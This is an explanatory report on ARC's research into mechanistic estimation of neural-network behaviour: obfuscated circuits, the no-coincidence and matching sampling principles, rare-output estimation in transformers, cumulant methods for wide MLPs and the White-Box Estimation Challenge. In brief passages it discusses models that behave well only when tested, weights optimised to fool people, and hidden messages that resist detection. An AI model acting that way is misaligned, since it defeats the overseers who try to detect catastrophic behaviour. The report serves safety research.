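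A circuit may always return 1 because of a simple pattern in its gates. After obfuscation, no efficient observer can tell whether the original had this pattern or a different one with the same effect. The original circuit and the random numbers that the obfuscator used still form a short explanation. A checker with both could rerun the obfuscator, confirm that it produces the obfuscated circuit, and find the pattern in the original. Such circuits are therefore compatible with Neyman's conjecture, but someone who has only the obfuscated circuit can't efficiently find the explanation. The short seed behind a secure generator's output is hidden in the same way.

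Winer, of the Alignment Research Center, accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if somebody could hide a network's structure this way.

### Recording structure during training

Winer proposes watching the network train, noting each new structure as it enters the weights, and converting it into advice for an estimator. The hope is that watching training will reveal structure that the finished weights conceal, just as watching an obfuscator work reveals the original circuit. ARC has since made it part of its formal goal to learn the explanation alongside the network.

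This assumes that the observer is there from the beginning. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi imagines ARC taking a finished method to a company that no longer trains models from scratch and only further trains a base model from 2024. Matolcsi thinks ARC would accept that the plan could fail in this case unless the company agreed to train a new model.

It also assumes that structure appears in pieces the observer can recognise at the time. If somebody inserts an obfuscated component in one step, or trains the network to copy one, the record of training may be no more informative than the finished weights. Winer admits that ARC has neither a catalogue of the types of structure nor a good way of encoding them.

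A log that accounts for every weight might still be too slow to use, like the short program that could regenerate AlphaZero. The observer has to condense the log into advice, and ARC wants this to take only a small percentage of the compute used for training. The work has to begin while a language model is still learning to predict text, before anyone knows which later behaviour will need explaining. Matolcsi finds the prospect of such a general explanation daunting.

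### Joining statistics and proof

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC in 2024, had a more basic objection to ARC's goal of a single formal language for heuristic arguments that would include both statistical reasoning and proof. He thought the two were separate subjects. Estimates for twin primes involve both, but DNA also involves both chemistry and information, and nobody concludes that a grand theory must unite those.

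Vaintrob dropped this blanket objection in early 2025 after a conversation with Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. Under that principle, the task is to explain a circuit's surprising behaviour completely or up to a small error, which requires both kinds of reasoning.

Suppose a circuit with five output bits never returns 00000. The reason may be logical, if the last step always sets the final bit to 1. It may instead be statistical. If the final bit depends on only three input bits, there are eight cases, and a random rule gives 1 in all of them with probability 1/256, which is unlikely but plausible. A third circuit might combine a part that tests cases of the Riemann hypothesis with a part that behaves like a random scrambling function. Explaining why it never returns 00000 takes a theorem for the first part and a probability for the second.

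Vaintrob still sees firm limits. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements, so some surprising behaviour may have reasons that the system can't prove. ARC replies that the advice given to Neyman's checker doesn't have to be a proof. It only has to help the checker distinguish circuits that might have P from random ones. This removes the need for a proof, but it doesn't show that suitable advice always exists. Cryptography raises a separate difficulty, because a circuit's behaviour can have a reason that only somebody with a secret key could discover. Vaintrob therefore doubts that heuristic arguments will help with the hardest forms of deception, such as hidden messages, and would rather see ARC study particular systems than pursue a universal language.

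### Facts that may have no short reason

Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, finds the no-coincidence principle dubious, though not absurd. The most awkward example for the principle in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, the size must be a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4.

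A naive estimate makes the conjecture look extremely unlikely. If each pair of rows in a random grid met the condition independently, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of size 668 would be around 2^-670,000. People find such matrices by using structure. For example, four copies of one matrix, with the signs in one copy reversed, form another of twice the size. But ARC couldn't find a simple argument that covers every multiple of 4, so it must believe either that the conjecture is false or that it is true for a simple reason nobody has noticed.

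*New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with others and the AI model Claude, announced a matrix of size 668 and others that fill every gap up to 2000. These matrices rule out a counterexample in that range, but they don't explain why a matrix should exist at the next size.

Matolcsi is more worried about facts that a network learns from the world. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and nothing inside the network explains why the text does. An explanation has to take some such regularities as given. But an explanation that also takes as given that a model behaves well whenever people test it can't reveal whether the model behaves well only because it is being tested. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may take as given, and put the chance that ARC's full plan works at about zero. Matolcsi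 reports that ARC's researchers usually said 10 to 20 percent.

In the 2026 reply on the same page, ARC now expects to explain everything that follows from the program and a known distribution of inputs, such as how much losing a queen reduces a model's chance of winning at chess against a given opponent. ARC would take facts as given only when they describe the outside data, and it would prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple because it takes few weights to represent, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

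This makes the claim bolder and easier to test, since the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can no longer dismiss a failure on a purely computational task as an unexplained fact about the world. It leaves open how to find the simple facts in real training data, which ARC says isn't its main focus yet. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) instead describes the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

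## Matching the accuracy of sampling on the same budget, 2025 to 2026

Anyone who can run a program can estimate its average output by sampling, so sampling is a natural standard for other estimates. If the program is run on N randomly drawn inputs, the expected squared error of the sample average is the variance of the program's output divided by N. In 2025 Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed that an estimate derived from the program's structure should be at least as accurate in the same time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

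ARC is interested in it because of rare events. Suppose a detector labels a network's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the overall rate is 10^-18, and measuring it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC expects such explanations to be used by an algorithm rather than read by people. They would be written in a formal language and might be as long and hard to follow as the network itself.

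### From a tolerance to a budget

The first version of the principle covers any design for a program, such as a neural network with a given arrangement of layers, and any weights θ that complete the design. For every design there should be an estimator, and for every θ an explanation, that meet four requirements at every tolerance ε:

- The explanation is at most a constant times as long as θ.
- The estimator takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the program.
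- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the program's output over random inputs.
- The estimator is mechanistic.

The second and third requirements define "affordable" numerically. The table shows how the accuracy of sampling varies with the budget for a program that returns 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest.

| Tolerance ε | Runs the estimator has time for | Largest error allowed |
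|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 0.0005 |

The explanation comes before the tolerance, so the same explanation has to work for every compute budget. An estimator with more time computes more of the details that the explanation leaves out.

ARC limits the explanation's length for two reasons. It wants to learn the explanation alongside the weights, which is practical only if the two are similar in size. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object's structure to be much larger than the object itself.

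The error limit is in one way stricter than what sampling achieves. The estimator has to meet it for every θ, while a sampler meets it only on average over the draws and exceeds the typical error about a third of the time. If a program returns 1 on every input, the variance is zero and so is the permitted error. A sampler gets this program right after one run, but a mechanistic estimator does so only if the explanation shows why the output never changes. The principle therefore relies on such behaviour always having a short explanation, which is the no-coincidence principle again.

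### What "mechanistic" rules out

Sampling meets the first three requirements on average without any explanation, so the principle's content depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Neyman describes a mechanistic estimator as one that deduces the average from the program's structure and so finds the reason for it, whereas a sampler only infers that there is a reason. A mechanistic estimator counts checked outputs as known terms and keeps its default for the others, as in Wu's formula for 100 evaluated inputs.

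Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule covers every object in the calculation as well as the finished network. If two neurons vary together on 100 inputs, the estimator may not conclude that they are correlated in general. Nor may it use deduction to build a complicated summary of the network and then average it over 100 samples.

Deductive methods may use randomness. Neyman suggests as a rough test that they avoid random and pseudorandom sampling, but says the test is not entirely correct. Winer explains that an estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine closely, as long as it draws no conclusion about the inputs it skips.

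Winer also makes an exception for facts about the outside world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, which have to be measured because they can't be deduced. Winer considers relying on such measurements safe because nothing has optimised nature to look good to people, whereas training has optimised the network's weights to do so, and possibly to fool them.

A method can still combine measured data with deduction. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 1, and the program squares its input. Averaging the squares of T sampled inputs estimates the program's mean output with an expected squared error of 6/T. Estimating the mean input from the same sample, squaring it and adding the known variance gives an error of about 4/T. Both errors shrink at the same rate as T grows, but the second method needs about a third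 fewer inputs for the same accuracy.

### Time to check half the cases

An example from Neyman suggests why deduction might keep up with sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of about 0.49, although presuming independence gives 0.5. If the 2^100 outputs were unrelated coin tosses, their average would almost certainly be within 10^-14 of one half, so the gap must have a cause. A sampler can detect the gap with about 10,000 runs, which reduce the typical error to 0.005.

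One possible cause is that several gates share an input, as in the three-input circuit traced earlier. An explanation that points out the shared input can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

Alternatively, only the first ten bits may matter. That leaves 1,024 cases, and 49 percent of them is about 502, ten fewer than half. The standard deviation for 1,024 coin tosses is 16, so a shortfall of ten is within ordinary chance variation. The explanation has to specify which bits matter, and the estimator finds the shortfall by running the cases.

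Now suppose the estimator has time for only 512 of the 1,024. It uses the true output for those and one half for the others. Each unchecked output is 0 or 1, so it differs from the default by 1/2, and the expected squared error is

512 × 1/4 / 1,024² ≈ 0.00012.

A sampler who draws 512 random inputs has an expected squared error of (1/4)/512 ≈ 0.00049, four times as much. The 512 draws cover only about 403 different cases, so some runs are wasted on repeats. Drawing 512 distinct cases would reduce the error to 0.00024, but the sampler would have to know which ten bits matter.

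| Runs | Typical error, mechanistic | Typical error, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0156 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.0151 | 0.0625 |
| 512 | 0.0110 | 0.0221 |
| 960 | 0.0039 | 0.0161 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.0156 |

With k runs, the mechanistic estimate's squared error is k × (1,024 − k) / 1,024² times that of sampling. This ratio peaks at a quarter when k = 512, so sampling comes closest to matching the mechanistic estimate at Neyman's budget. Because of examples like this, ARC aims only to match sampling in general, but it expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure.

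The advantage depends on a good default. If 30 percent of the 1,024 outputs were 1 and the explanation did not include this information, the estimator would use 0.5 for the unchecked half and return about 0.4. That error of 0.1 is five times the sampler's typical error. Such a low share would be about 13 standard deviations from one half, so ARC would conclude that the explanation had omitted some structure. Neyman holds that a mechanistic estimator can do worse than sampling only when the explanation omits structure. This position is coherent, but no single failed explanation counts against the principle, because a critic would have to show that every explanation of the permitted length fails.

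### A billion signs

Winer illustrates the same method with a sum from number theory. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. From 1 to 10, it is +1 for 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) for all i up to 2^30, or about 1.07 billion.

A sampler that evaluates 1,024 numbers chosen at random and averages their signs has a typical error of 1/32, or about 0.03. A mechanistic estimator starts with an average of 0, on the presumption that each sign is equally likely to be + or − and that the signs are unrelated. After evaluating 1,024 numbers, it adds up their signs and divides by 2^30, the total number of signs, instead of by 1,024. If the remaining signs behave like coin tosses, its typical error is about √(2^30) / 2^30 = 2^-15, or 0.00003. A sampler would need about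 a billion draws to match that accuracy.

Nearly all of this accuracy comes from the presumption, because the 1,024 evaluations together can move the estimate by at most a millionth. If the presumption were wrong, the estimator would do badly. For example, if 51 percent of the signs were +, the true average would be 0.02. The mechanistic estimate would stay near 0 even after many thousands of evaluations, and sampling would be more accurate than it after about 2,500 draws.

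Checked cases can also mislead. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that the running total of these signs never rises above zero from 2 onwards. The first counterexample is 906,150,257.

Winer's post treats the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, as unproved. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for any exponent above 1/2, the total of the signs up to N is at most a constant times N raised to that exponent. Mathematicians already knew that the average tends to 0. The proof shows that it shrinks almost as fast as an average of coin tosses would, so 0 is a very good default for large N. The theorem gives no figure for 2^30 because the constants are unspecified,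 but a computer can calculate that total exactly.

Winer writes that the lack of correlation between signs would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is right for the average over all pairs. The square of the total equals N plus twice the sum of the products of all pairs of distinct terms, so a small total keeps the average product close to zero. But the hypothesis doesn't make the signs independent. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 has a total that never exceeds 1, yet each sign determines the next. A separate conjecture, by Sarvadaman Chowla, concerns whether λ(n) and λ(n + 1) are uncorrelated.

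Some of the signs are related. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2n) is always −λ(n). More generally, the signs of the 172 primes below 1,024 determine the sign of every number that has no larger prime factor. There are more than 50 million such numbers up to 2^30, and working through them would take far more than 1,024 steps. Doing so would still leave about 95 percent of the signs unknown and would reduce the typical error by less than 3 percent.

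The same proof covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, as Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This gives a similar limit for evenly spaced classes, such as every seventh number, so narrowing to one of them leaves the long-run frequency unchanged, as in von Mises's random sequences. Narrowing to perfect squares does change it, because their signs are all +1. A quick program can recognise perfect squares, but there are only 32,768 up to 2^30, so correcting for them moves the estimate by just 0.00003.

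### An explanation that states the answer

The first version of the principle has a loophole. If a program's average output is 0.3172, the explanation can be just that number, and the estimator can copy it. This is short, fast and accurate but explains nothing, and the only requirement that counts against it is undefined.

ARC closes the loophole by adding a context, c, to the program's input. For a network that reads text, c might be the first half of a document and x the second half. The estimator now has to estimate the average output over x for a c that somebody draws at random after the explanation is fixed. The error requirement becomes

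average over c of (estimate − true average for c)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance for c.

An explanation could still list the answer for every context, but *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a plain-language guide to the principle, points out that such a table would exceed the length limit. For example, a 30-bit context has about a billion possible values. At seven bits per answer, the table would take 7.5 billion bits, while a million 32-bit weights take 32 million. With a ten-bit context, all 1,024 answers would fit easily, so the length limit rules out the table only when there are many more contexts than the explanation has room for.

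ARC requires accuracy on average across contexts, not in every context. If the context could be any program, an estimator that had to be accurate in every context would have to understand the worst possible program without advice, because the explanation comes before the context. Requiring accuracy only on average allows large errors in a few contexts. With 10,000 runs and outputs that are half 0 and half 1, the permitted mean squared error is 0.000025, so an estimator that was exact everywhere else could be wrong by 0.5 in one context out of every 10,000.

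Neyman describes an extreme case with no weights and no explanation, in which the context is a random program that must stop within a million steps. An estimator that met the requirement for every ε would eventually be accurate for each program, and would have to find any structure without help. Neyman calls this "arguably bold". The guarantee for any one program would also be weak. If the program is one of 2^20 equally likely programs that return 0 or 1, the bound on the average error guarantees an error below 0.01 for that program only after about 2.6 billion runs. A sampler reaches a typical error of 0.01 after at most 2,500 runs. An estimate for one program therefore still depends on the class the program came from.

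### Learning the explanation with the network

So far the principle requires only that an explanation exist. ARC's "train and explain" version adds an algorithm for finding one. A training algorithm turns a string of random bits into weights, and an explaining algorithm turns the same bits into an explanation. The explaining algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error requirement applies on average over both the random bits and the contexts.

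Because the explaining algorithm has the random bits, it can repeat the whole of training and observe each step. If it takes exactly as long as training, a developer who wants an explanation needs twice the compute. Neyman considers that a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. The earlier version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so training can find the worst possible weights and the explaining algorithm can find the best possible advice.

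In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano says it is very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation. He is less confident that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it was. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they found by hand, and he hopes gradient descent can likewise explain what gradient descent has found. He puts the chance of this at less than 50-50. For now, anybody can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can derive the rate from its weights.

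### Whether the estimator must be able to check

Neyman's conjecture about reversible circuits included a checker that had to reject all advice for most random circuits. The matching sampling principle has no such checker, so an explanation may contain claims that the estimator can't confirm. Neyman defends this choice by pointing out that, in the train-and-explain version, the error requirement already guarantees accuracy on average, whether or not the estimator can verify the explanation.

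Neyman adds that some useful facts have no short proof. Suppose training tries a million random settings of a program with 1,024 cases, where each setting's outputs are like a fresh set of coin tosses, and keeps the setting with the most 1s. Its average output will be about 0.576. With 512 runs, an estimator that has no information about the search will be off by about 0.038, while a sampler will typically be off by 0.022. If the explanation includes how training chose the setting, the estimator can use 0.576 as the default for unchecked cases, and its typical error falls to about 0.011. But confirming that training chose the setting this way would require repeating about a billion evaluations.

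A version with checkable explanations would need to give the estimator more time. ARC proposes multiplying the budget by the length of θ. Numbering a million settings takes 20 bits, so here the estimator would get 20 times as many runs as the sampler, which is enough. When the sampler gets fewer than about 43 runs, its own error is larger than 0.076, so a default of one half is accurate enough. Once the sampler gets 52 runs, the estimator has enough to cover all 1,024 cases. But for a network with a million weights, the budget would grow at least a millionfold, and Neyman doesn't expect anyone to be able to run that much computation.

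*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, whose author has since warned of major errors in it, formulates the problem with a second machine that measures the quality of an explanation. This score would let someone search for good advice without trusting its source. Neyman also suggests giving the estimator a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the weights. The estimator can check this advice by running the program and comparing the result with θ. Neyman hopes that any structure that could mislead an estimator would also make the weights compressible in this way, but is unsure whether an explainer could find the shorter program during training.

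Unchecked advice seems acceptable when the person relying on the estimate also ran the explaining algorithm and knows that it works for that kind of training. It is much riskier when the advice comes from someone who wants a particular answer, like the selective arguers who revealed only the positive terms of a sum.

### Where matching sampling is not enough

The smallest budget a sampler can use is one run. On a single known input, one run gives the exact output, and it is mechanistic under Winer's rule because it requires no assumptions about other inputs. The estimator can therefore satisfy the principle by running the program. The principle is nontrivial only for averages, and it does not help with a program that takes too much computation to run even once.

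Matching sampling is also a low bar for rare events. If a program returns 1 with a small probability p, the variance is about p, and always answering 0 gives a squared error of p², which is within the limit for any budget of fewer than about 1/p runs. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point about a combination lock that might never open, for which a guess of zero is already very accurate. For the detector with a rate of 10^-18, a million runs allow an error of 10^-12, which is a million times the rate, so matching sampling there would give no information about the risk. ARC argues that an estimator able to match sampling for all weights would have to exploit structure, and would then beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks. This is a hope about how such estimators would work and doesn't follow from the principle.

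A commenter on *ARC progress update*, a copy of Neyman's 2025 post, objected that the principle uses only the simplest kind of sampling as its standard. Suppose a program returns 1 for half of the inputs whose first 20 bits are all 1, and for no other inputs. A sampler who knows that the first 20 bits must be 1 can fix them, draw the other bits at random, and divide the fraction of draws that return 1 by 2^20. This method, called importance sampling, gives a good estimate of the frequency, while a thousand ordinary draws would almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

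The reply on the same page is that better samplers work by exploiting structure, which a mechanistic estimator can exploit too. It also applies the principle to the whole improved sampling procedure, treated as a new program with its random draws as the input. At ε = 1, the principle requires an estimate of that program's average in about the time of one run, with a squared error no larger than the procedure's own variance. That would match the improved sampler. In the reply's words, this only "almost follows", because each new program counts as a new design, and the principle allows a different estimator for each design.

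In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano states a stronger conjecture, that on every problem mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra compute than those from the best empirical method. ARC's published results cover narrower problems, such as estimating the average output of wide networks with random weights (*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*). *Where did D go* objects that all of these results fix the input distribution before the estimator runs, whereas the original purpose was to search for distributions on which a network behaves catastrophically.

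## Tests on neural networks, 2024 to 2026

Researchers check an estimate of a network's behaviour against the true answer, which they usually get by running the network billions of times. The tests so far therefore use small networks and randomly generated inputs.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. Each network takes a short string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the token with the highest score. The task was to estimate how often a network outputs a given token when each input token is drawn independently from a stated distribution, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Spanish. The target tokens had true frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in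 a billion, which Wu and Hilton measured with 2^32 runs (about 4.3 billion). Each estimator could use about 2^16 (65,536) runs. Plain sampling with that few runs would nearly always return zero, so they used the best constant guess to represent it.

Two of the estimators used importance sampling, favouring inputs that made the target token more likely. One adjusted each position in the input separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that jointly made the target more likely.

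The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which doesn't need an input that produces the target. The simpler one fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The better one recorded the 512 numbers from which the network's last step calculates the scores, for each of 65,536 random inputs. It split each record into two parts, chosen to be uncorrelated across the inputs. It then assumed the parts were independent and paired every first part with every second part, which gave about 4.3 billion artificial records. The estimate was the share of these that produced the target. If both parts contribute equally to an event with a probability of one in 100 million, this method can detect it with about 10,000 runs. If only one part matters, the method has no advantage over plain sampling.

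The score was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table shows averages over eight input distributions.

| Layers | Constant guess | Normal curve | Recombined parts | Importance sampling, separate positions | Importance sampling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
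| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Recombining the parts did better than the constant guess but worse than both kinds of importance sampling. Many more runs improved it only up to a point, still short of importance sampling, because the remaining error came from the presumption of independence.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because, unlike importance sampling, it doesn't have to find inputs that produce the target. If a network computed SHA-256, nobody could find an input for a chosen output, but it would still be easy to estimate that output's probability as 2^-256.

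### A different score, a different winner

The score is infinite when a method estimates zero, as some often did. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true frequencies, which would be unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same networks without this adjustment, using a score that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

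They also added a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common events. It starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, replaces the rest with altered copies of those, and repeats. If each of eight rounds keeps a tenth of the set, the estimate is one in 100 million. Each round narrows the reference class, and the method only has to estimate what fraction of the previous class remains.

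When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer networks and tied with recombining on the two-layer network. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombining did better because it tends to overestimate.

All these methods start from sampled inputs or activations, so their accuracy depends on how representative the samples are. The method that Parulekar and Liu added draws its altered copies from a distribution fitted to sampled activations. Some estimates were far too low where that distribution matched extreme values poorly, as with hexadecimal inputs.

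### Describing a layer by its cumulants

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. (Gabriel Wu, who worked with Hilton on the transformers, is a different researcher.) The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, then applies an activation function, usually ReLU, to each result. The weights were drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the width, or number of neurons in a layer. The average was over inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

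The estimator receives the weights of one particular network, which allow a more specific estimate than the network's shape alone. Someone who knew only the shape would have to estimate 0 for every output, because positive and negative final weights are equally likely.

With one hidden layer, the method gives the exact average. Each hidden neuron adds up normally distributed inputs, so its total is also normal. The average of ReLU over a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is about 0.399σ. Multiplying these averages by the final weights and adding the results gives the average output.

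From the second hidden layer on, the totals are no longer exactly normal, and the full joint distribution of a layer's values is too complicated to store, so the method stores the layer's low-order cumulants instead. First-order cumulants are the averages of individual neurons. Second-order cumulants are the variances of individual neurons and the covariances between pairs, which measure how two neurons vary together. Third-order cumulants involve three neurons, or the same neuron more than once, and capture patterns such as lopsidedness that averages and covariances miss. In a normal distribution, all cumulants of third order and above are zero.

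A matrix multiplication changes the cumulants by a simple rule. The new averages are weighted sums of the old ones, the new covariances use products of two weights, and the new third-order cumulants use products of three. Each new value is a sum of many weakly related ones, so its distribution is close to normal. The higher-order cumulants are therefore small in a wide random network.

The method must approximate the effect of the activation function. If two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1 before ReLU, and their covariance is 0.1, the method multiplies that covariance by ReLU's average slope for each neuron, which is 1/2. This gives 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025, close to the exact figure of 0.0258 for jointly normal values. The same shortcut would give each neuron a variance of 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, although the true variance is 0.341. As the network gets wider, covariances between different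 neurons shrink, along with the error in estimating them, but a neuron's variance and the error in estimating it do not.

Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these variances separately, and do something similar for higher-order cumulants that repeat a neuron. When the highest order they track is odd, they also keep one total from the next order. In a test without these two corrections, the error stopped shrinking as width increased, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. For wide networks, these few statistics matter more than many small covariances.

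### Two theorems

The highest order tracked, K, determines how detailed the description is. A layer of width 256 has 256 averages, about 33,000 distinct second-order cumulants, 2.8 million of third order and 183 million of fourth order. For a fixed depth, the mean squared error shrinks as 1/n^K as the width n grows. A sampler needs about n^K runs to match this error, and each run takes about n² operations. The table leaves out constant factors.

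| K | Squared error | Sampling time for the same error | Basic method | Factorized method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n³ | n² | n² |
| 2 | 1/n² | n⁴ | n³ | n³ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n³ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁶ | n⁵ | n⁴ |

The factorized method stores the highest-order cumulants in compressed form, so it gives the same estimate in less time when K is 3 or more. At width 256, the estimate with K = 3 is as accurate as sampling with roughly 17 million runs.

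The theorems guarantee a smaller advantage than the table suggests because they cover every tolerance, including those slightly too strict for a given value of K. For a squared error slightly below 1/n², second-order cumulants are not enough, and the basic method with K = 3 takes about n⁴ operations, the same as sampling.

The first theorem shows that the basic method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², where n is the network's width. This matches sampling. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and independent normal weights. The tolerance ε may shrink as the network widens, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The second theorem also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². The factorized method then takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster than sampling.

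Both results concern the average error over random networks, so an individual network may have a larger error. The matching sampling principle would require accuracy for every setting of the weights. The proofs also don't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues expect they can extend them.

ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always do strictly better than sampling, as measured by cumulative squared error, which is the sum of an estimator's squared error over all budgets. For sampling, this sum grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, without limit. To keep it finite, an estimator must improve faster than sampling by roughly a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports finite sums for several problems, including estimating the share of possible answers that solve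 a random logical puzzle. It also reports a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, which shows that this speedup isn't always possible. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling.

### Gains in shallow networks

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, using K from 1 to 4. They compared each estimate with the average of 2^34 (about 17 billion) runs, and repeated the tests on five random networks of each shape.

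At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was about 10 to 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement that spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, made sampling at most about ten times more efficient.

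These figures are counts of arithmetic operations. The advantage is smaller in actual running time, where the methods still beat sampling for two hidden layers, but ARC says that they often lose to it. The researchers' Python code spends much of that time on a small share of the operations, which it performs inefficiently.

Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. For these, the method estimates each one-dimensional average by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points and combining the values. Wu and colleagues concede that this step is arguably not mechanistic.

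### Deeper networks

The error of the cumulant method grows with depth, unlike sampling error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for L hidden layers, the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where the constant depends on K. Their experiments roughly fit this. If the squared error scales as the bound does, doubling the depth doubles it for K = 1 and multiplies it by 16 for K = 4.

In late May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on these results. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's methods "break down as the depth grows" and predicts that the best possible algorithm will avoid sampling entirely. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge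 is LIVE* reports that the next round raised the depth to 32. The compute budget was enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs per network.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive. The first full round didn't support ARC's prediction about the best possible algorithm, though the prediction may still be right.

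A participant's forum post, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method also became unstable. Fourth-order tracking ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. The post covers only published methods, so it leaves out the teams with the lowest errors, which had published nothing.

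Combining the two approaches worked better in at least one case. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a write-up of a Phase 2 entry, describes an estimate that gives three quarters of the weight to a covariance method and one quarter to sampling. It reports an error 24.85 percent below its baseline on 100 public test networks. Unrelated errors would produce a gain of about this size if sampling's squared error were three times the covariance method's. The combined squared error would then be (9/16 × 1) + (1/16 × 3) = 0.75 times that of the covariance method alone.

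### When more detail makes the estimate worse

Wu and colleagues found that raising K can increase the error in narrow networks, especially those with many layers, even when there is enough compute for the extra work. The conjectured error formula may explain why. Suppose, for illustration, that the formula's constant grows 20-fold each time K rises by 1. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, L/n is 1/64, so raising K by 1 multiplies the error limit by 20/64, or about a third. At width 16, L/n is 1/4, so the same change makes the limit five times larger.

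This is consistent with Reichenbach's argument that splitting a class never lowers the long-run success rate, because he assumes that the reasoner knows the true frequency in each part. A cumulant description is more detailed at a higher K, but it still omits all cumulants above order K, and its values for later layers are estimates. Errors in a detailed description can make it predict worse than a rough one.

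*A technique census of Phase 1* reports a test in which a contestant estimated the last layer's averages from other statistics. Accuracy improved up to the fourth order, then got worse, even though the statistics were exact. The sums behave like an asymptotic series, whose first few terms approach the answer before later terms move away from it.

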